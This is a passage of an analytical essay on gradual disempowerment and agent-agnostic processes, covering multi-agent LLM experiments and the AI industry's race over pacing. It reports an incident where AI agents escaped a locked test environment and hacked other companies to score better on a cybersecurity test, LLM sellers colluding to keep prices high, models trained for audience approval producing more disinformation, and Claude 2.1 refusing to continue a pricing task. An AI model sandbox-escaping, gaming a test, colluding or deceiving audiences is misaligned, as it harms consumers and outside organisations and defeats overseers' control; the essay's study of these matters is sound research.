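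So before AI, the schools exist whoever rules, and afterwards whether they survive depends on the ruler's aims. In Critch's terms, dependence on human labour is a beneficial RAAP, and AI ends it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that kind rulers wouldn't last, because those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to competitors who don't.

Competition between institutions can occur without a loss of their dependence on people, and the reverse is also true. An oil-rich government without serious rivals can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Companies in fierce competition may still have to treat workers well if they can't replace them. Competitive pressure to produce explains why people lose their jobs, and the loss of dependence explains why institutions might then stop looking after them. Critch and Russell had already made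 the point about dependence for companies in a closed production web. *Gradual Disempowerment* extends it to states and culture.

The paper's survey of related work cites three works by Critch: TASRA, the 2024 essay, and a 2020 research agenda written with David Krueger, who is also one of Kulveit's co-authors. The paper says one of the risk types in TASRA matches the risk it describes. Its reference list doesn't include the 2021 post that introduced the term "RAAPs", and it explains its thesis without using that term.

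| | Production Web (2021) | Industrial dehumanisation (2024) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | Companies | Companies, led by industries that build machines | The economy, culture and the state together |
| Why people lose control | Competition rewards automation | The same, and a minority accepts replacement | Competition removes people, then institutions stop needing them |
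| Human aims that matter most | Boards' wish to keep up | Successionists' indifference to human survival | Nobody has to want the outcome |
| Remedy | Gentler competition and well-aligned AI | Strong industries that serve people | Several ways to slow it, but no complete plan |

### Whether owners would lose their power

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) revived, in a new form, the objection that the Production Web needed misaligned AI. Davidson argued that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment thesis either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. If people earn no wages, he reasoned, all income still goes to people, because people own the capital. Even if AI systems earn wages, their owners can make more copies until the wages barely cover the cost of running them, and governments can tax the rest. He also saw no reason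 why competition should lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner can let them run a business without ever checking in and still keep the profit.

Like Shulman, Davidson thought that truthful AI advisers would warn the few dozen people who lead the major powers and AI companies, and that such a small group could reach an agreement. At worst, he thought, they could sit in bunkers while their machines competed above ground, then take control of whatever their side had won. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

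David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the argument about capital in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that owning an economy at the start doesn't guarantee a large share of what it becomes. He pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created, and that kings who had once owned everything became figureheads.

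The economic researcher Matthew Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the same aristocrats, and asked Kulveit and colleagues whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power might be good. He argued that the aristocracy declined as a class, but its members didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. Barnett thought people could live on their investments, as retirees do, with laws to protect them from far more powerful agents. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight. Another reader doubted that such laws would hold, arguing that chimpanzees could not have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law.

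Both uses of the history are fair up to a point, since a group can lose influence without becoming poor. But the aristocrats lived in a society that still depended on human work, so its farms, courts and hospitals served people with the same needs as theirs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the thesis, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs supply hundreds of smaller firms. The AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and people who use them freely get ahead. Users come to believe that it is fine for an AI to pursue its own projects, and choose assistants that play down the risks. People who object start fewer AI companies, so they own less of the economy each year. Successionism spreads because it justifies what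 people are already doing, much as Kulveit suggests.

This version depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years, which Davidson doubted would happen. People would set millions of very fast systems to work on alignment. If those systems were honest enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

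### AI as an extension of its user

Another critic argued that corrigible AI would solve the problem. By "corrigible", the critic meant that a system acts as part of its user and has no separate agenda, like a prosthetic leg. An independent AI agent is more like a sedan chair, which other people carry. In this view, people with corrigible systems become more capable as the technology improves, so their abilities keep pace with those of machines.

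One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race or try to gain an advantage by committing their side in advance to positions it couldn't abandon. States with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out later. The co-author wasn't certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

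The co-author also imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but other people in the city want the land, and governments and companies tax it or bid for it. Even monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then run out of money paying rent.

This analogy challenges Christiano's view that a small fraction of today's wealth could support everyone, because in it the cost of living can rise as fast as the economy grows. Suppose someone has 60 in a fund that earns 10 per cent a year, and pays rent of 5 at the start of the first year. The remaining 55 earns 5.5, which would cover the rent indefinitely if the rent stayed at 5. If the rent also rises by 10 per cent a year, the fund's return only keeps pace with the increase, so the fund lasts twelve years, the number of years' rent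 it could cover at the starting price. A fund that started with 1,000 would last two hundred years.

A loyal AI adviser can't rescue the poorer client just by matching other advisers' returns. The client needs a public income or a limit on rents, and both require a government that still answers to its citizens. If rents rise more slowly than returns, the client's fund lasts longer and may never run out, so the outcome depends heavily on whether machines and people compete for the same land.

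Even a system that serves its user may change what the user produces. Unlike a prosthetic leg, an assistant that drafts someone's plans might influence what that person wants to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI. If those teams work faster but produce work that reflects different values than people's work would without AI, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values even while every system still has a human user.

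### Whether people would push back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in gradual scenarios all feedback makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He similarly criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's mathematical model of self-improving AI, which assumes that only limited resources disrupt the AI's progress. Historically, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course.

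Much of this conflict could come early, because people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or vote for a ban long before it can do their jobs. Jedlička calls a break of this kind a social singularity, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself. Fear could also speed up AI development if each country expects its rival to build advanced AI first.

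Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that the systems undermine one another's defences. Voters might try to protect jobs through the state, for example, while automated companies use their profits to influence both the state and the voters. But Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much resistance would stop the process, so a reader can't tell how robust they think it is.

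The timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength. Strikes and mutinies work while employers and armies still need people. Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until the problems appear, because people will then understand them better and have powerful AI to help. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's influence depends on institutions needing them, people will also have less bargaining power by then.

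## Experiments that change which AI fills a role

Researchers can apply the substitution test to a simulated market or fishery by giving the roles to a different AI model under the same rules. They can't rerun a real economy with different companies to find out whether automation would still push people aside. Several groups have swapped models in simulations like these since 2023, usually to answer other questions.

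Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that keep stepping aside in the same direction. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when fishing crews overfish a lake they all depend on. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when shops keep their prices high. The same tendency to hold back from competing could therefore preserve the fish in the first case and harm shoppers in the second.

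### Sellers that keep their prices up

Most of the agents in these experiments are large language models, AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of text and follow written instructions called prompts. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing companies over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both companies' past prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The product cost 1 to make. If each seller chose the most profitable price given the other's, they would settle at 1.47, while a single owner of both companies would charge 1.92.

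GPT-4 charged more than 1.47 under both prompts that Fish and colleagues tried. When they told it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. When they stressed profit instead, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92. To find out why, they restarted the runs from early rounds with altered notes. A note about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 0.04, and a note about undercutting the rival lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' plans therefore helped to cause the high prices, whereas Gode and Sunder's random traders produced an efficient market without any plans.

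In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. They also report the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose quantities rather than prices divided the market between them. High prices thus seem to persist when the language model changes.

Other substitutions do lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period.

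| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22 per cent |
| Two patient sellers, one using a model less than half the size of the other's | 21 per cent |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 per cent |
| Two sellers, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7 per cent |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0 |
| One patient seller and a simple trial-and-error program that keeps learning | 8 per cent |
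| Three patient sellers | 36 per cent |
| Four patient sellers | 11 per cent |
| Five patient sellers | 3 per cent |

The size of the model made little difference, because the larger one took the lead on price and the smaller one followed. Patience mattered much more, since replacing one patient seller with a short-sighted one removed more than half of the markup, and replacing both removed the rest. The prompts set patience by changing what the sellers were trying to achieve, so this market was agnostic about one kind of ability but sensitive to aims. The rows with more sellers show that it was also sensitive to structure.

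### What a seller can see

Competition is harsher when the goods are identical, because the cheaper seller gets every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, first tested such a market with seven learning programs that adjust their prices using only numerical feedback. They paired the programs in every combination for ten million rounds. Of the 21 markets without a program called UCB, which favours options that might still turn out well, 20 ended at competitive prices. Five of the seven markets with UCB did too, but two copies of UCB kept prices near the highest the rules allowed. Even with identical goods, competition constrained most of the programs filling the seller roles, but not all.

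Bichler and colleagues then set up language models in two ways. In the first, the model set a price every round and was given the full record of both sellers' prices. In the second, it was given only a summary of its own results, and every 25 rounds it set the probabilities that a program used to draw prices. When two sellers set up the first way competed, prices stayed high and customers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When both were set up the second way, customers kept 95 per cent.

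The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the researchers varied these one at a time in a market with less similar goods. They scored prices from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the level that maximises joint profit. Asking for probabilities instead of a price left the score near 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, as did replacing the full record with a summary. The score fell to 0.13 with all the changes together and a new decision only every 50 rounds. Each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely within some variants, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

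These results make it harder to say what counts as replacing an agent. A human manager who loses access to a competitor's price list is still the same manager. But an AI seller's owner decides what it sees, what it remembers and what its goal is, and these settings could be classified as part of the agent or as part of its situation. In these experiments, changing them moved prices further than changing the model's size did. For a regulator, that effect matters more than the classification. Limiting rivals' access to each other's prices might achieve more than requiring them to use models of different sizes.

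Hiding rivals' prices doesn't always work, though. In one run, only one of the two sellers could see its rival's prices. The other inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it took 71 per cent of the profit. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last hundred rounds, compared with a competitive level below 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.36.

Changing the model can also change who profits, even when prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues put a seller with full records against one with summaries, and let both see their rival's prices. Prices stayed high with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra set to reason before answering. The seller with summaries took 86 per cent of the profit late in the run with Gemini, but the seller with full records took 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Each result comes from a single run, so the reversal may be due to chance.

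### Training a model to win an audience

The pricing experiments left the models unchanged. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete as sellers writing pitches for real products, candidates writing campaign statements, and social media users writing posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

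This training is selection in the literal sense, since it copies winning messages and discards losing ones. But it selects among one model's messages, and no company or model is eliminated. Hammond and colleagues warn that selection pressures can give AI systems undesirable dispositions, through competition or the human data they learn from.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each kind, before and after the second version of the training.

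| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

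Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the prompts told the models to be truthful. The first version of the training raised it in the same nine. This is evidence of a pressure that pushes different models in the same direction. The one exception is large, because Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training while Qwen's contained almost three times as much.

The amount of harm still depended on the model. Llama misrepresented products more often before the training than Qwen did after it, so a company that wanted honest advertising would have gained more by choosing Qwen than by skipping the training. For disinformation in campaign statements, the training mattered more than the choice of model. It is therefore too simple to say that competition makes AI deceptive, or that a better model would solve the problem.

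The word "bargain" also fits Llama's results better than Qwen's. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat its original ones only 50.5 per cent of the time, so it became less honest without selling noticeably more. Llama's new pitches won about 56 per cent of the time, and real people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons when El and Zou tested them. If dishonesty can rise without any gain in sales, some of it may be a side effect of the training method rather than a way of winning sales.

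### Fishing from the same lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests conflict instead of collusion. In its simulation, GovSim, five AI agents fish from a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch the agents talk, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a river.

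Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all now superseded, and filled all five roles with the same model in each run. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for a full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed it in 7, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The rules were identical, so the outcome depended heavily on which model filled the roles. The researchers attributed most failures to models that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. The resource lasted longer when a prompt asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

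Another experiment added an agent with different aims. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 to 5. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and the others persuaded it to take less. Their conversation worked as a control loop, like the friends who keep the group together on the way to the restaurant, but it wasn't reliable.

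In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used newer models and let the agents make their own laws. They write each law as a short computer program, preview its effects and vote on it. A law can limit catches, move money or exile a member. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if it has neither fish nor savings. Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral five times each, and counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and no agent starved.

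When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, groups without laws succeeded in 21 of 40 runs and groups with laws in 30. The difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents. Groups without laws failed in all 40 runs, and groups with laws succeeded once.

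Scarcity thus made the choice of model matter much less, as one would expect from Satz and Ferejohn's argument about tight constraints. Rehm then tried two changes to the harshest version, one to improve the agents and one to improve their situation. Letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws or voted raised the number of successes from 1 to 11. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 11.

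The two changes scored equally but led to different outcomes. All the successful groups that reasoned at length had exiled members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five. This difference would matter to the exiled agents' owners, though not to someone who cared only about avoiding starvation. Rehm didn't test the two changes together, so it is unclear whether their benefits would add up or overlap.

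Most groups failed at the voting stage. Models often proposed exiling a named member but passed only 1.6 per cent of such laws. In a separate test, Rehm put variants of one exile law to the vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the exile would happen in a later round. Adding one sentence could raise a model's willingness to approve its own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. So even under severe scarcity, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on how the question was put.

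### Races and restraint

High prices and a full lake last only while nearly every agent holds back. One short-sighted seller removed more than half of the markup, and one greedy newcomer reduced the GPT-4o groups' successes from eight to five. Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in single runs with several sellers. Three language models that all saw full price records kept the market price at 0.26, and four kept it at the ceiling of 0.36. In three-seller markets that mixed set-ups, the price fell to between 0.11 and 0.12, about the competitive level.

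Prices can fall and a lake can be emptied even if only some participants push for it. The experiments therefore support agent-agnosticism best for races, in which a few eager participants can force the others to follow. They count against it for outcomes that depend on shared restraint, where replacing one participant can change the result. Replacing every participant can still change the outcome of a race, as the two patient sellers show.

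The Production Web is a race, so this pattern favours Critch. But the pricing experiments also show language models avoiding a race without a contract or a court to enforce one. The boards in the story of the automated chief executive also wanted to avoid a race but couldn't arrange it. Their AI systems might do better if each could see whether its rivals still held their check-ins, as the sellers could see each other's prices. Relying on this would be unwise, because restraint had almost disappeared with five sellers and an economy has far more companies.

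### What the experiments hold fixed

Different language models may behave alike because they have learned from the same text. Keppo and colleagues note that the training data include textbook accounts of competition, and Fish and colleagues think it plausible that academic papers on collusion, including their own, influence how models set prices. If shared text explains the similarity, the agreement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that the market itself produces high prices. The ordinary learning programs were not trained on text, and most of them ended at competitive prices. A fair test of agent-agnosticism needs to fill the same role with agents of different origins. Hammond and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating AI systems against a variety of others.

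The fishery experiments have a related limitation. Piatti and Rehm each filled a whole community with one model, which replaces everyone at once, while companies in an economy usually change one at a time. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses one model throughout, but does so on purpose, so that differences in ability don't turn some agents into leaders and others into victims. This is sensible for isolating the effect of relationships, but it has the same limitation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives all agents equal rights, and adds an agent with the right to take everything left in the pool.

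Short games can make an outcome look more stable than it is. Fish and colleagues ran their pricing experiments for 300 rounds, Bichler and colleagues ran theirs with language models for at most 2,000, and the fisheries lasted no more than twelve. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language model held its price high for about 200 rounds while a learning program stayed just below it and took most of the profit. The high prices would have looked stable if the run had stopped at round 150, but the language model later lowered its price, and both prices had fallen to about 0.19 by the end.

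Experimenters also choose which models take part. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller in a market. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one that found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once saying that its advice might take advantage of consumers. A company would have had the same reason to choose GPT-4, so Claude 2.1 would not have set any of its prices. Bichler and colleagues found a similar incentive to switch to language models, because those that saw only summaries took more than 70 per cent of the profit against four ordinary learning programs.

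Owners in these markets could not drop a model that earned too little, and companies could not grow or go bankrupt. An experiment that allowed all of this would show whether replacing one seller with a more scrupulous model changes the market, or whether the change lasts only until the owner replaces that model.

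## The race among AI companies: changing the agents or changing the rules

In the race to build stronger AI, unlike in the experiments, companies can grow, fail and copy each other. Critch gives this race as an example of a harmful process. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes AI companies' race to the bottom on safety standards as a RAAP because any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. If so, putting more careful people in charge of one company should barely change how soon dangerous AI arrives.

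In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories know the industry, but their view also gives them an excuse for carrying on, so it needs checking against what companies have done.

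### When a company goes ahead

A simple model helps to interpret these events. A company is deciding whether to train a dangerous new AI model. It gains *g* by going ahead and pays a penalty *f*, such as a fine. Going ahead raises the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would cost the world *L*. The company's concern for others, *c*, is the weight it gives to that loss. It goes ahead if:

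*g* − *f* > *c* · Δ*p* · *L*

Suppose that *g* is 10, *f* is 0 and *L* is 500. If every rival holds back, the company would create most of the danger by itself, so Δ*p* is 0.1. If a rival is going ahead anyway, Δ*p* is only 0.01. A company with *c* = 1 therefore holds back in the first case, because its expected loss of 50 exceeds its gain of 10, and goes ahead in the second, where the expected loss is only 5.

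| Concern for others, *c* | If all rivals hold back | If a rival goes ahead | Penalty that stops it even if a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 10 or more |
| 0.1 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 9.5 or more |
| 1 | Holds back | Goes ahead | 5 or more |
| 3 | Holds back | Holds back | None needed |

In this example, the race is agent-agnostic only over a range of agents. Once one company has gone ahead, another will follow whether its *c* is 0.1 or 1.9, but a company with a *c* above 2 stays out. A single careless company can also start the race. Five companies with *c* = 1 could all hold back indefinitely, but if one of them gets a new owner with *c* = 0.1, it goes ahead and the other four follow.

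A penalty above 10 stops every company in the table, including one that cares about nobody. The figures are invented, and real companies don't know Δ*p* or *L*. But the model separates three things that could slow a company down: caring more, facing a penalty, and coming to believe that it adds more risk than it had thought.

### Replacing a chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The board brought in Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured slowing AI development, as interim chief executive. Shear held the post for about three days before Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

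OpenAI's course was robust, since it survived the removal of the company's leader, with the employees and Microsoft acting as the control loop. But the episode is poor evidence of agent-agnosticism, because the employees insisted on having one particular person back. The company itself may have been easier to replace than its leader, since the employees would probably have done similar work at Microsoft if they had left.

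The episode also didn't reveal what OpenAI would have done under a leader who wanted to slow down. The board hadn't presented the dismissal as a decision about speed, and Shear didn't have time to make such a decision himself.

Altman slowed down in 2026, at least briefly. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The same person still held the role, so the most likely explanation is that he now thought the risk was greater. In the model, if a company with *c* = 1 raises its estimate of Δ*p* from 0.01 to 0.03, it expects a loss of 15 and stops even while its rivals continue.

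### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add little risk. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right, but promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

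Anthropic's reasoning corresponds to the drop from 0.1 to 0.01 in the model. It is sound for a single company but becomes dangerous when a whole industry adopts it. If five companies have such a clause and a sixth abandons its safeguards, all five can loosen theirs without breaking a promise, and each can correctly say that it added little risk. OpenAI's condition limits the damage by requiring the company to stay safer than the least safe one.

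A company can also pause first and resume if no rival follows. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends such a trial pause against Scott Alexander's argument against pausing alone. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. Irving also denies that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do. To keep that promise, a company would have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

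The number of rivals affects whether a trial pause can work. Suppose every company has *c* = 1. With two companies, a pause by one leaves the other facing the full Δ*p* of 0.1, so it stops too. With five, a pause by one leaves each of the others with three active rivals. Their Δ*p* is still 0.01, so they continue unless the pause convinces them that everyone else is about to stop.

### Copying caution

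AI companies can copy a rival's caution as well as its speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He expected that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet.

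Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

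Altman replied the same day, agreeing about pacing. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling the evaluators "a great idea" and promising to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported this direction. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Who fills a role seems to matter, because one company's decision led a competitor to change its promises within hours. But involving evaluators was the easiest of the three steps, and the other two depended on governments. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

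Amodei attributes the copying to competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. In the model, this competition acts as a penalty that employees impose on careless companies, without the need for legislation.

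The size of that penalty depends on who works there. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces an estimate that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory signed the July statement. These figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Signing was also easy, because the signatories were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

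Employees may not keep this power for long. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return because the company couldn't operate without them. As AI does more of the research, a threat to resign will count for less, whatever the staff are demanding. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

### Companies that think they make the race safer

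Even a very careful company may join the race if it thinks joining would make AI safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders aimed to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. If the company does lower that risk, Δ*p* is negative.

A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives a numerical example of this reasoning. A company thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that things go well if it moves quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does so instead. It therefore believes that going ahead lowers the probability of disaster by 0.2. With *c* = 1, the right side of the inequality is −100, so the company would go ahead even if doing so carried a penalty of 100. Greater concern makes it more determined to go ahead, because the right side falls to −300 at *c* = 3.

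The earlier result, that a penalty above 10 stops companies, therefore holds only for those that believe they don't reduce the danger. A company that believes it does reduce the danger will stop only if the rule is an enforceable ban or a penalty too large for it to bear. So a company that replaces a careless chief executive with a conscientious one may keep racing, for different reasons.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes this belief, arguing that Anthropic induces others to race by racing towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. The disagreement is about the sign of Δ*p* and is hard to settle because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. A company also has an obvious motive to believe that its participation helps.

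### A six-week delay

Amodei announced a bigger sacrifice on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

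Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time this would gain. Lifland's research group, the AI Futures Project, used its computer model of how AI could speed up its own development to simulate a six-week delay to a pretraining run while other research and development continued. The pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model, though Lifland thought the true delay would be slightly longer.

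The gain is small because so much of the work continued. A rough calculation, which isn't the group's own, shows how six weeks without the new model can delay research by only a few days. If the model would have made research 6 per cent faster, 42 days without it would delay research by 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

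Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the first of the same two milestones by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

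Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing by 126 days for every 60 days of waiting, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

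The delay of two to three days doesn't show that the race is agent-agnostic. It was short mainly because Anthropic continued its research, so it could have been just as short even if no rival had taken Anthropic's place. A proper test would require a leading company to stop research as well as pretraining, and someone to measure how quickly others caught up.

The announcement is a slightly better test of whether investors punish restraint. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have judged the delay too small to matter. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and be using the delay to refine them, as it would have done anyway.

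### Persuading one company or all of them

The model explains why it can be easier to persuade a whole group than one of its members. If five companies with *c* = 1 all go ahead, the first adds 0.1 to the probability of disaster and the other four add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.14. Each company gains 10 but counts an expected loss of 0.14 × 500 = 70, so its score is −60. If one drops out, it loses its gain and the probability falls only to 0.13, so its score is −65. All five therefore keep going, though each would score 0 if they all stopped.

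To get one of these companies to stop alone, a campaigner would have to double the company's concern for others or impose a penalty of 5, and this would lower the probability of disaster by one percentage point. All five would stop, with no change in their values, if each had good reason to believe that the other four would stop too, and the probability would then fall by 14 points. Critch's advice about the walkers applies most readily to what the post calls a "fragile consensus", in which people continue mainly because the others do.

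Outside evaluators could give each company a reason to believe that its rivals will hold back. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Verification may be enough for companies with a *c* between 0.2 and 2 because, unlike the boards that dropped their check-ins, they don't gain by cheating when their rivals hold back. Careful leadership then matters because it keeps every company in that range.

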